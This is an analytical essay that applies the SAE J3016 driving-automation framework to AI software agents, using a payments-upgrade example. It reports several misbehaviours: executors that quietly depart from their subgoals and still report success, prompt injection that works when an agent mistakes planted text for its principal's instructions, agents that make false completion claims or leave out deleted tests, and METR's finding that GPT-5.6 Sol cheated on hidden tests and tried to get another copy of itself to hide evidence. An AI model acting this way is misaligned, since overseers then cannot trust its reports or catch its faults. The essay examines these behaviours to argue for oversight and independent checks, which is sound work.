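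Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They kept the screen the same and gave GPT-5.6 Sol impossible subgoals, which it returned to the planner in 0.4% of cases. When they added correct facts about the state of the game, the rate rose to 94.5%, while random facts made no difference. The actor could return a blocked subgoal but usually failed to detect that it was blocked.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues have the planner and actor describe the state separately. A program compares the descriptions, and the two models discuss any conflict before acting. With Sol as planner and Terra, the weaker model, as actor, this raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%, almost exactly what Sol achieved alone.

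Executors may also replace the planner's step with one of their own. A language model acting as judge found that executors had departed from their subgoals in 31.1% of the failed runs. In the payments upgrade, the planner might tell the executor to make the refund page use the new function. The executor has difficulty doing this, so it keeps a copy of the old library just for refunds and reports success because the tests pass. Two steps later, the planner tells it to remove every old copy, and refunds stop working.

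An executor can reasonably change how it carries out a step as long as the result is the one the planner expects, and it should report any other change. 3T's sequencer chooses between magnet and gripper without a call to the planner, and would be less useful if it needed one. Both methods attach the robot to the hull, which is all that the planner's next step requires. Keeping the old library, however, changes something that a later step depends on, so the executor should report it.

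### Different kinds of layer or longer steps?

In driving, steering and overtaking differ in their time scale and physics. A software agent's planning and execution, however, may differ only in the size of the step. For example, a planning step might be "update the refund page", and an execution step might be "replace this line".

Robot engineers did not fully agree on what distinguishes the layers of their systems. Albus, in *The NIST Real-time Control System (RCS) An Applications Survey*, distinguishes them mainly by the bandwidth of their control loops, which is roughly how quickly they can respond, so the layers differ in degree. Gat divides them by memory and prediction, which looks more like a difference in kind, but he says this division came from experience with robots and not from theory. He adds that "fast" and "slow" are relative to the environment, so a controller could contain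 a planner if the world changed slowly enough.

For most of the payments upgrade, the world does change slowly enough, because the agent works on a copy of the code. Plan-and-Act's planner runs as often as its executor, so the two don't differ in time constant as Michon's levels do. Gat's test doesn't separate them either, because even the lowest layer has memory and foresight. A language model that edits a file usually has a record of the earlier steps in its text, and it may predict what the tests will do. By these measures, the layers of an ordinary agent differ only in the length of their steps.

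CaMeL is an exception. Its planning model chooses the tools but cannot read the untrusted data, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot choose tools. Merging the two models would remove the protection. This is a difference in kind, but it exists because the designer restricted what each model can see and do, whereas a car has to respond faster to a gust of wind than to a slow lorry whatever its designer prefers.

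A scale for agents could omit this boundary. The agent's dynamic task includes both the plan and the edits, so a single loop and a planner–executor pair should receive the same level if they perform the same functions and leave the same role to people.

### Who sets the planner's goal?

The planner that Erdogan and colleagues describe starts from the user's request and works out how to fulfil it. They call it a component for "strategic decision-making", which suggests that it decides what the agent is for. In J3016's sense, though, the user made the strategic decision by choosing to follow the top contributor.

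NIST likewise writes of "goal-defining" behaviour at the higher levels of 4D/RCS. Each level receives a goal from the level above and divides it into subgoals for the level below. A human commander at the top decides what kind of operation to conduct and under what rules of engagement. The upper levels thus define goals for the levels below them while pursuing the commander's. Similarly, the 3T repair robot's planner combines routine maintenance with the inspections and repairs that a human supervisor assigns.

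A robot, too, can plan a route without choosing the destination. Alfred's deliberator found its own way through the maze, which would be a strategic function under J3016, but the contest fixed where it had to deliver the coffee.

Likewise, in the payments upgrade, a planner could decide to update refunds before the checkout page, run the tests after every file and release on Wednesday night. If the company replaced it with another planner, the order and the release night might change, but the company would still want the same result. A planner may adopt subgoals that go beyond the company's request, but it doesn't need them to plan.

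## Noticing and responding to events

An agent can correct a stale plan only if it notices what has changed. In driving, noticing and reacting are together called object and event detection and response (OEDR). This is the part of the dynamic driving task (DDT) that determines whether a person has to watch the road.

### From detection to response

In clauses 3.18.2 and 3.19 of J3016, SAE International breaks OEDR into five activities: detecting objects and events, recognising them, classifying them, preparing a response and carrying it out. Monitoring the driving environment includes only the first four.

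The clauses don't define each activity, but this example shows one reasonable reading. A car detects a shape near the edge of its lane, recognises it as a cyclist, and classifies the cyclist as slower traffic that may swerve. It prepares to respond by checking whether the next lane is free and how much room it will need. It then responds by moving over and passing.

SAE International defines external events as situations that require a response. Its examples include lane markings and traffic signs as well as other vehicles, so an event need not be sudden. Monitoring can be intermittent, since drivers who look away briefly to tune the radio or adjust the heating can still check the road often enough to drive competently.

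The right response to an event can depend on how long it lasts. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 highway feature that relies on visible lane lines briefly can't detect them, so it continues by other means, such as following the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. Similarly, when a network fault makes a command fail, a software agent should try again if the fault lasts a second but change its plan if it lasts an hour.

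### Why Level 3 requires complete OEDR

A Level 2 feature has only limited object and event detection and response (OEDR), so the driver has to handle the events it misses without knowing in advance which ones they will be.

Suppose an event that needs a response occurs every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and the feature handles 99% of them. It misses about four an hour, and the driver has to watch for all 360 to catch those four. At 99.9%, the feature misses about one every three hours, but the driver still has to watch for all 360. The driver can stop watching only from Level 3 up, where the feature takes on every event in its operational design domain (ODD).

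"Complete" describes how the work is divided, so a Level 3 feature can still make mistakes. It can also ask for help if it notices in time that it needs it. The person then only has to be receptive, which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring. For example, someone can become aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored either.

The distinction also applies to the engineer in the payments upgrade. If she has to read the payment log all night in case the agent misses something, the agent's OEDR is limited. If she can sleep until it phones her, she is receptive, and the agent performs the complete OEDR.

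### Between events and across them

J3016 counts a system's performance as "sustained" only if the system both responds to events and keeps operating between them (clause 3.28). Neither automatic emergency braking nor conventional cruise control qualifies, because emergency braking does nothing between events and cruise control doesn't respond to them.

The definition can include hard braking, depending on whether the system also drives between emergencies. In a vehicle built only for automated driving, SAE International counts emergency braking as part of the system's driving because the same system drives the rest of the time.

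Software companies already use tools that meet half of the definition. A program that blocks a release whenever a test fails resembles emergency braking, because engineers still do all the other work. A script that copies a database every night, whatever else is happening, resembles cruise control.

An agent that can both notice and respond to events can still fail by stopping too early. If the agent releases the new version at eleven at night, reports success and stops, nothing is watching the payments at two in the morning. A car trip has an obvious end but a release doesn't, so the company has to say how long the agent's job continues afterward.

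### Events in an agent's work

The objects around an agent include files, test reports, messages, permissions and running services. The table lists six events that could affect the payments upgrade.

| Event | How the agent could find out | A possible misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| A command fails | The tool returns an error message | A lasting fault, when the network failed for a second |
| A colleague changes the same code | The agent compares its copy with the shared code | A harmless edit, because the tests passed earlier |
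| The company sends a new message | The harness adds it to the next round's text | A separate job, when it corrects the current one |
| The harness refuses permission | The refusal replaces the tool's result | A technical fault to work around |
| The budget runs out | The harness reports what remains | The end of the job, when half the edits are missing |
| A card network has an outage | The payment log shows failures | A fault in the new release |

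An agent can hardly miss a failed command or a refused permission, because these are replies to something it has just done, but a colleague's edit or an outage can happen while it is busy with something else.

Suppose the agent released the new version on Wednesday night, and at two in the morning one card network stops answering. The five activities might go as follows:

1. **Detection.** The payment log shows that 30 of the last 100 payments failed, compared with two or three on a normal night.
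2. **Recognition.** All 30 customers used the same brand of card, and every failure has the same error message: the card network did not reply in time.
3. **Classification.** The fault could lie in the new library or in the network. The agent makes a test payment from the staging copy, which still uses the old library, and that fails too. An outage is now the likelier explanation.
4. **Preparation.** Restoring the old version would not help. Hiding that brand of card at the checkout might, but the company has kept decisions about losing a payment method for itself. The agent can still inform the engineer.
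5. **Response.** The agent sends the engineer the evidence, leaves the release in place and keeps checking until payments recover.

The third step matters most here. If the agent wrongly blames the new library, it undoes a good release and customers still can't pay. If the library is at fault and the agent blames the network, it waits while the shop loses sales.

### Why agents often sense only when they act

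A driver can watch the road while steering, but a model in the basic loop receives no new input while it generates output, and it doesn't run at all while a tool is working. If the tests take twenty minutes and the company cancels the upgrade one minute after they start, the agent finds out at least nineteen minutes later. In the simplest harness, which adds only tool results to the model's input, the agent sees a colleague's edit only if it happens to open the file.

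*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents a method for giving a model new input while it is still reasoning, without retraining it. In the simplest test, the model starts on a mathematics problem or a question about a picture and then receives a missing detail or a correction. Qwen 3 models could use the new input, although in the picture tasks it sometimes arrived after the model had answered.

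Most agents instead have to check for events periodically, which engineers call polling. If an agent checks every *T* minutes and an event is equally likely at any moment, the agent sees the event *T*/2 minutes after it happens on average, and almost *T* minutes after if it happens just after a check.

| Time between checks | Average wait | Longest wait | Checks in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
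| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 48 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 480 |

Frequent checks shorten the wait but cost more. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *H* the length of the watch in minutes, *p* the probability of a failure during it, and *d* the loss for each minute that the failure goes unnoticed. The expected total cost is

*cH*/*T* + *pdT*/2,

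which is lowest when *T* = √(2*cH*/*pd*).

Suppose each check during an eight-hour night watch costs £0.05, the chance of a failure during the watch is one in twenty, and each minute a failure goes unnoticed costs £2. The best interval between checks is √(48/0.1), or about 22 minutes. If each unnoticed minute costs £200 during the day, the interval falls to about two minutes, so a loss a hundred times larger justifies checking only ten times as often.

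With event notification, the payment system alerts the agent when failures rise. The agent can then respond as soon as the harness can start the next round. But someone has to foresee the event and set up the alert. An agent that relies entirely on alerts is receptive in J3016's sense and isn't monitoring.

### Two ways of waiting

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of different ways of waiting for an event. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, a calendar and a share-trading site. One task is to report when a share reaches $500, and another is to apply for any new job that mentions a particular software tool. Scripted events change the sites over ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent has to keep watching until the end.

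One version of the agent could pause for as many seconds as it chose. The other had a tool that waited for a condition described in ordinary words. A conventional program handled detection by comparing the text of the page with an earlier copy once a second. A language model ran only when the program found something new, and it handled recognition and classification by judging whether the change met the condition.

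The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models in the test and by now an older one.

| | Pausing for a set time | Waiting for a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the 10-minute version | 68% | 75% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Tasks completed in the 40-minute version | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
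| Median reaction time | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the seven-task difference in the ten-minute version. The pausing agents typically slept for five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all. By the *T*/2 rule, such pauses add only a few seconds to the delay. Running the model and completing the task must therefore have taken most of the 42 seconds, so shorter pauses would barely have reduced the delay.

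The pausing agent failed mainly by stopping too early. It sometimes ended the job by reporting that it had looked and found nothing, although the user had asked it to keep looking. This explained most of its failures in the 40-minute version. An agent that stops this way does not perform its task on a sustained basis, even if it reads the page well.

The condition tool did worse on tasks that require the agent to do more than watch, completing 50% of them compared with 60% for pausing. In some of these tasks the agent has to open every conversation to find an attachment, and a program that compares the visible page can't detect what is inside an unopened one. Looking can also have side effects for an agent, whereas a driver can look at a pedestrian without changing anything. In one task the user asks the agent not to open any conversations, because the senders would then see that their messages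 had been read.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

An agent can fail to respond properly for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots and other operators, published a model of situation awareness with three levels. Perception is noticing what is relevant, comprehension is understanding its significance, and projection is anticipating what will happen next. A driver may perceive a ball rolling into the road, comprehend that children are playing nearby, and expect one of them to run after it.

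Detection and recognition correspond roughly to perception, and classification to comprehension. SAE International has no separate name for projection, but preparing a response usually requires it. During the outage, for example, an agent that expects many more customers after seven in the morning has a reason to wake the engineer at six.

Agents most easily miss changes that trigger no notification. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) simulates a user's affairs over periods that can last weeks, and its tasks include 1,483 such changes. If a booking's status changes, for example, the agent finds out only if it remembers the booking from days earlier and checks it again without a reminder.

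*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in small teams. In its "taking initiative" tasks, a colleague may be struggling or a job may have no owner, and nobody asks the model to act. GPT-6 Astra scored 87%, Gemini 4 Argon 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 72%, while several smaller models scored below 10%. The researchers counted only tasks that a model could solve alone when given all the facts, so the failures don't come from a lack of technical skill. A model that noticed the problem but kept quiet also failed, so the scores reflect both noticing a problem and deciding to act on it.

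### Reports that arrive late or twice

Comprehension can fail even when the agent has the information. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests main agents that give parts of a job to subagents and continue working while they wait. In one example, a subagent reports that all tests pass. Another subagent then cleans up the code, so the report no longer applies to the current version. The main agent gets no message saying so, and if it relies on the report, it releases untested code.

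The benchmark has 200 tasks, in which results arrive late, out of date, twice, in conflict with one another or not at all. For each event, the researchers listed what the agent must change, what it must leave alone, what it must not do and what it must test again. The score is

100 × (*P* + *Q*)/2,

where *P* is the average over the requirements that apply and *Q* measures the outcome. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of three requirements and reached the right outcome, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2, or about 83.

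Across all tasks, the nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1. They did worst when a message arrived twice, averaging 8.6. An agent should usually do nothing about a duplicate, because treating it as new may lead the agent to repeat work or send the same order again. All nine also completed fewer whole tasks when results arrived one at a time than when they arrived together, with averages of 26.0% and 29.7%.

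Zeng and colleagues then instructed three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every result, which raised the scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Replanning more often can't do much about poor comprehension, because an agent that misunderstands a report will build the misunderstanding into its new plan.

Agents also have trouble with changes that the user states openly. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request while the agent is working on a website. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions from the old request, although the user's message was impossible to overlook.

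### Clocks that run while the model thinks

In most tests of agents, the world doesn't change until the agent acts. Meta's AI researchers introduced an exception, the Gaia2 benchmark, in *ARE* (2025). *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and a clock that keeps running while the model reasons, so new emails and messages can arrive during that time. The harness collects the notifications and adds them to the text before the model's next run, so the agent still senses only between actions.

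Two of its seven categories directly concern events. In Adaptability, the agent might arrange to view a property with a friend, then have to change the calendar when she suggests another time. In Time, it might ask colleagues who is ordering a taxi and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes the Time category as including the decision whether to act now or wait for a notification.

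GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%. It scored 40.4% on Adaptability but 0.0% on Time, where no model exceeded 8.5%. When the researchers stopped the clock during the model's reasoning, GPT-5's score on Time rose to 34.4%. So in about a third of the scenarios, it could work out what to do, but not in time. Endsley's levels describe what an operator knows, so they don't cover this failure. OEDR does, because it includes responding to the event, and an appropriate response that comes too late doesn't count.

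The slowness can also be seen as a failure of projection. An experienced driver knows roughly how long it takes to overtake and doesn't start if the gap is too short. An agent that could estimate its own thinking time might reason less when a deadline was close. Froger and colleagues similarly recommend quick reasoning for routine steps and longer reasoning only where a task needs it.

These scores are from 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) is a multilingual version that leaves out Time. Its wording is ambiguous, but it appears to list Time among the categories that the best systems were still furthest from mastering in August 2026.

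### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection works when an agent misclassifies what it reads. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has detected the text correctly but mistaken it for a message from its principal.

Drivers face a similar problem. SAE International mentions a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign, and a driver who flashes her headlights to encourage someone to overtake. Both create conditions that an automated vehicle's system senses and has to take into account, but neither becomes the vehicle's driver. Similarly, a web page's author creates conditions that an agent has to take into account, but the agent's principal is still the company.

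An agent can't ignore every instruction in a document. The payments library's release notes may tell users to run a command before upgrading, and following that advice is part of the job. The agent has to judge whether the step serves the company's goal and whether the source has authority over the agent. This is hard for a language model because the company's request and the release notes arrive in the same text.

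Wu and colleagues tested models on a related but easier task, resisting a teammate who keeps pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 93% and 98%, while two of the open-weight models scored below 60%. These scores don't show how often the same models would obey a planted instruction, which may look harmless or official, because the teammate in these tests pushes openly.

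An agent that rarely obeys planted instructions can still be dangerous, because attackers can try repeatedly. If it obeys one in a hundred and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers can also learn from their failures, whereas potholes and lane markings don't change in response to a driver. This is a good reason for designs such as CaMeL, in which the model that reads untrusted text can't choose the agent's tools, even if it misclassifies the text.

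### No highway code for software

Road users share most of their signs, signals and rules. Learners study them for the driving test, and drivers can still recognise most of them after crossing a border. A manufacturer can therefore list most of the objects a feature has to handle. The list will have gaps, such as the empty bag that a remote assistant had to identify, but an object like a bag is the same in every town.

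Software has some shared conventions, such as the standard code for a missing web page, but much of what an agent meets has a meaning specific to the company. In one company a failed test means that nobody may release anything, while in another two tests have failed for years and everyone ignores them. The agent has to classify the same event differently in each company, and the engineers may know the rule without having written it down.

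Roads also limit how far a driver has to look, which is why 4D/RCS could plan a vehicle's tactics with a 500-metre map. In the payments upgrade, there is no similar limit on where relevant events can occur. For example, the supplier might announce on its own website that it will stop maintaining the library, and the agent would have no reason to visit the page.

"Complete OEDR" therefore has no fixed meaning for agents in general. An agent's maker would have to list the events the agent covers, where it looks for them and how soon it will notice them. For the payments upgrade, the maker might promise that the agent will detect failed payments within two minutes, colleagues' changes before each release and the company's messages before each action. If the list didn't include the supplier's plans, the company would know that it had to follow those itself.

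## Checking and reporting its own work

An agent can run into outside problems, such as a card network's outage, but it can also make its own mistakes, such as editing the wrong line or misreading a test result. Driving systems make mistakes too, and the J3016 level determines who has to watch for them.

### Who watches the driving system

SAE International distinguishes between monitoring the user, the driving environment, the vehicle and the automation. Monitoring the automation (clause 3.18.4) means evaluating whether the system is performing its share of the dynamic driving task (DDT) appropriately. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver does this, for instance by checking that adaptive cruise control keeps a proper gap on a curve. From Level 3 up, the automated driving system (ADS) monitors its own performance.

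The six subtasks of the DDT don't explicitly include self-monitoring. Clause 8.11 adds it by widening object and event detection and response (OEDR) so that, for a driving automation system, events include the results of its own actions, such as undiagnosed errors and changes of state. A system can easily record a fault that a sensor reports. An undiagnosed error is harder to detect because it may show only in its effects, such as the car drifting towards the kerb while every component appears to work.

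At Level 3, the ADS monitors its own driving, but SAE International expects the person in the driver's seat to notice evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4 and above, the ADS monitors the vehicle too. In one of the standard's examples, a faulty brake pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. With a Level 2 feature, the driver notices and corrects the car's position or switches the feature off. A Level 4 system detects the drift, corrects it and keeps driving with reduced performance until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

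A software agent depends on its tools much as an ADS depends on a vehicle's brakes. It might check every edit in the payments upgrade and still not notice that the program that runs the tests has been skipping half of them.

SAE International also distinguishes monitoring a feature from supervising it. A driver who supervises a feature not only monitors it but also responds when it does something inappropriate and performs the rest of the DDT.

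### Crash reports come from companies

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the manufacturers and operators that the regulator has named to report certain crashes. A company has five days to report a crash with serious results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an injured cyclist, if its system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report many crashes with less serious results, usually in monthly reports. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

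The company's duty to report begins when it learns of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts or received the car's own data. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged, noted that it places no duty on individual consumers, and mentioned plans to turn it into a regulation.

The order also covers Level 2 features, even though the driver has to monitor them. The duty to report to the regulator therefore doesn't depend on who has to monitor the feature. A car may record much of the information in the report, but a company is responsible for its accuracy.

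A driving system does report some things to its user. When a Level 3 ADS loses a radar sensor, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving at a lower speed for several seconds. Without this alert, the person may not know to take over, so giving it is part of the system's job. A crash report comes later and goes to an outsider who wasn't expected to take over driving.

### Four acts in the payments upgrade

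"Checking the work" can refer to several acts, which a company could assign to different people or programs.

| Act | Example | Part of the agent's dynamic task? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a step | Run the refund test again after correcting the function's name | Yes |
| Testing the finished result | Make a trial payment with every brand of card | Yes |
| Stating what was done | Report that the upgrade is live and that two tests did not run | Yes, when it hands the job back |
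| Accepting the result | Decide that the new version is good enough to keep | No |

Checking individual steps clearly meets the three tests for the agent's dynamic task. Testing the finished result does too, because without it the agent has no good basis for deciding whether to stop or carry on.

The final report was hard to classify in the hierarchy of operations. It normally ends the basic agent loop, so it also hands the job back to the engineer, who may rely on it in deciding to go to bed. In this respect it is more like a Level 3 system's alert than a crash report, so it makes sense to include it in the task. By contrast, if the upgrade leaked customers' card details, the company would have the duty to report the leak to a regulator, even if the agent drafted the letter.

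Acceptance doesn't qualify because it settles whether the result is what the company wanted. The agent can show that 99.2% of payments succeed, but the company has to decide whether that is enough.

### The case for each boundary

Some people would regard all checking as part of the agent's work, because work is unfinished until it is checked. Annett's definition of an operation, which includes feedback, supports this view. Mistakes also accumulate. If one edit in five contains a mistake and nobody checks, the chance that all fourteen files are right is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. If checking after each edit reduces mistakes to one edit in a hundred, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%. An agent that leaves this checking to an engineer does the equivalent of a Level 2 feature's job.

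Others argue that a check is worth little unless someone else performs it. Under the accounting rule called separation of duties, the employee who enters a payment should not also approve it. The rule guards against cheating, but it also helps with honest mistakes. If the agent misunderstands how refunds work, it may write a faulty refund function and then a test with the same misunderstanding. Suppose that one upgrade in ten contains a fault. If a separate checker misses a fifth of these, 2% of upgrades go live with a fault. If the agent checks its own work and misses four-fifths, 8% do.

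J3016 describes a similar idea, the failure mitigation strategy, which in some vehicles brings the car to a controlled stop if the ADS has failed so badly that it can't perform the fallback. SAE International classes this as a function of the vehicle, not of the ADS. A harness that stops an agent at a spending limit is comparable, because the limit works even if the model's output makes no sense.

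A compromise is to make the agent responsible for checking its steps but let the company decide whether to accept the work. The best argument for this is that checking applies an existing standard, while acceptance includes judging whether that standard was the right one. An agent can find out whether every test passes, but if it could also decide that passing the tests was enough, it would be setting part of the goal.

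The compromise seems to fit J3016 best, but it doesn't settle who should test the finished result. That depends partly on how well agents detect their own mistakes and what they do when they find one.

### Finding faults without fixing them

In a 2023 paper on self-correction, Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models to review their answers to reasoning problems without any outside information. The models' accuracy tended to fall, because they often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

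Those models are now old, and an agent that runs tests gets outside feedback all the time. The finding is more relevant to work that no program can score, such as deciding whether an argument is convincing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for use of the model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in tabular data that affect a model's predictions. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, where 6 is the best score. The papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

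Each agent could check its work by sending a draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, not the reasoning behind the paper. The agents also used three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agent's checks on individual steps often worked. In the project on tables, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the project on personas, the agent tested a rival method under equal conditions, and the result overturned the main claim of its own paper.

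The subagents also found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and they did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. But the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although addressing the criticism required new data or a different method. The reviews listed the most serious faults beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

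In SAE International's terms, the agents monitored their work but didn't supervise it well, because they failed to respond adequately to what they found. This weakens the argument for a separate checker. The reviewing subagent was fairly independent, but its criticism helped little because the research agent still decided how to respond.

The agents also missed problems that take no judgment to find. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which a short program could have detected. Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, even though their papers hadn't met their own standard.

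Their reports were honest, however. When the agents submitted drafts at the original deadline, they disclosed that their own review was a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues then gave them another day. The researchers read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an agent had written them and, as coauthors of the study, might have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, produced similar failures, so a fault in the first harness is a less likely explanation. The results are weaker evidence of how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers. A proper test would need to include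 some good papers.

### When the test is wrong

Software tests can reject correct work or pass incomplete work, as OpenAI found when it examined two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026. A pass or fail result is therefore not always reliable, even though it makes software look easier to check than research.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and its solution counts if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

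The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the model has to make a diagram tool read extra information in the code. The tests check for a new function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where flawed tests are probably common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, but problems outside the audit may have flaws too.

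OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, yet the best models had passed 80.3% of them all. By that estimate, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that the models passed. Some of these passes may be good solutions, but others may be incomplete work that the tests were too weak to catch.

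The audit also compared two ways of checking the tests. In the first, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task. The first method identified 200 broken tasks and the second identified 249. The gap was widest for tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the first method. OpenAI regards the agents' labels as conservative, though the engineers could also have been too strict. If the engineers were right, agents tend to miss tests that check too little. This flaw would hurt the web shop most because such a test gives no warning.

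Both kinds of flaw could occur in the payments upgrade. An old test might use the refund function's former name and fail even though refunds work, in which case the agent would be right to change the test. But another test might fail because refunds are broken, and changing that test would hide the fault. Either way, the edited test would pass, so the company couldn't tell from the result which had happened. A simple precaution is to let the agent propose changes to existing tests but have someone else approve them.

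### Passing without doing the work

An agent may also exploit the test itself. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another case, it made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

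The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, even though the model's work was the same. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so these results don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat in ordinary work.

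They do support a separate check of the finished result. An agent that has to make every test pass by Friday could do so by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Hiding some tests from the agent would help only if it couldn't reach them, since the tests in METR's example were hidden too. The company would need to run the final tests on a system the agent can't read or change.

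METR concluded that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI shared. The incidents included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behaviour. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

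METR's position shows that independence is a matter of degree. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A company that relies on a separate checker should ask who chose it, what it could see and who could stop it from publishing.

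### Counting false reports of success

The agents in the Kaer system sometimes made false completion claims, reporting that a job was finished when it wasn't. The two research agents, however, admitted that their papers were not good enough. These systems did very different jobs, so the contrast doesn't show which model is more honest.

Any figure for false claims also depends on what it is a share of. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 upgrades.

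| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades that succeed | 80 | 95 |
| Failures the agent admits | 15 | 0 |
| Failures it reports as successes | 5 | 5 |
| False claims as a share of all jobs | 5% | 5% |
| False claims as a share of failures | 25% | 100% |
| False claims as a share of reported successes | 5.9% | 5% |

Agent B is more capable, and its reports of success are slightly more reliable. But it never reports a failure, so its reports don't help the company find the five bad upgrades. Agent A's reports identify three-quarters of its failures. If a developer published only the first percentage, the two agents would look the same.

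A report can also mislead by omission. An agent may correctly report that all tests pass but leave out that it deleted two of them. The company could ask for a report that lists each requirement, the evidence that the agent met it, and anything the agent didn't check. An engineer has limited time to read reports, but she can verify such a list faster than a general assurance. The harness could also attach its own record of commands and results, which the model can't edit, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it ran.

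### Acceptance in advance

If the company does not want to inspect every result, it could write its conditions for acceptance into the request. For example, the new version may stay if every test passes and fewer than 3% of payments fail in the first hour. The agent then checks its work by comparing the results with these conditions, but the company has already decided what it will accept.

This is only as reliable as the conditions. If no test covers the gift-card page, the upgrade can meet every condition while gift-card refunds fail. A careful agent might notice the missing test, write one and report the problem. But if fixing the refunds means keeping the old library for another month, the company has to choose between them and the Friday deadline.

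## Automating some functions while a person keeps the rest

Even if the company in the payments example sets its acceptance conditions in advance, it still has to decide who watches the agent while it works. In driving, the driver supervises the system at Levels 1 and 2, where the system performs part of the dynamic driving task (DDT) and the driver does the rest. Many agent products divide the work similarly.

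### The driver's share at Levels 1 and 2

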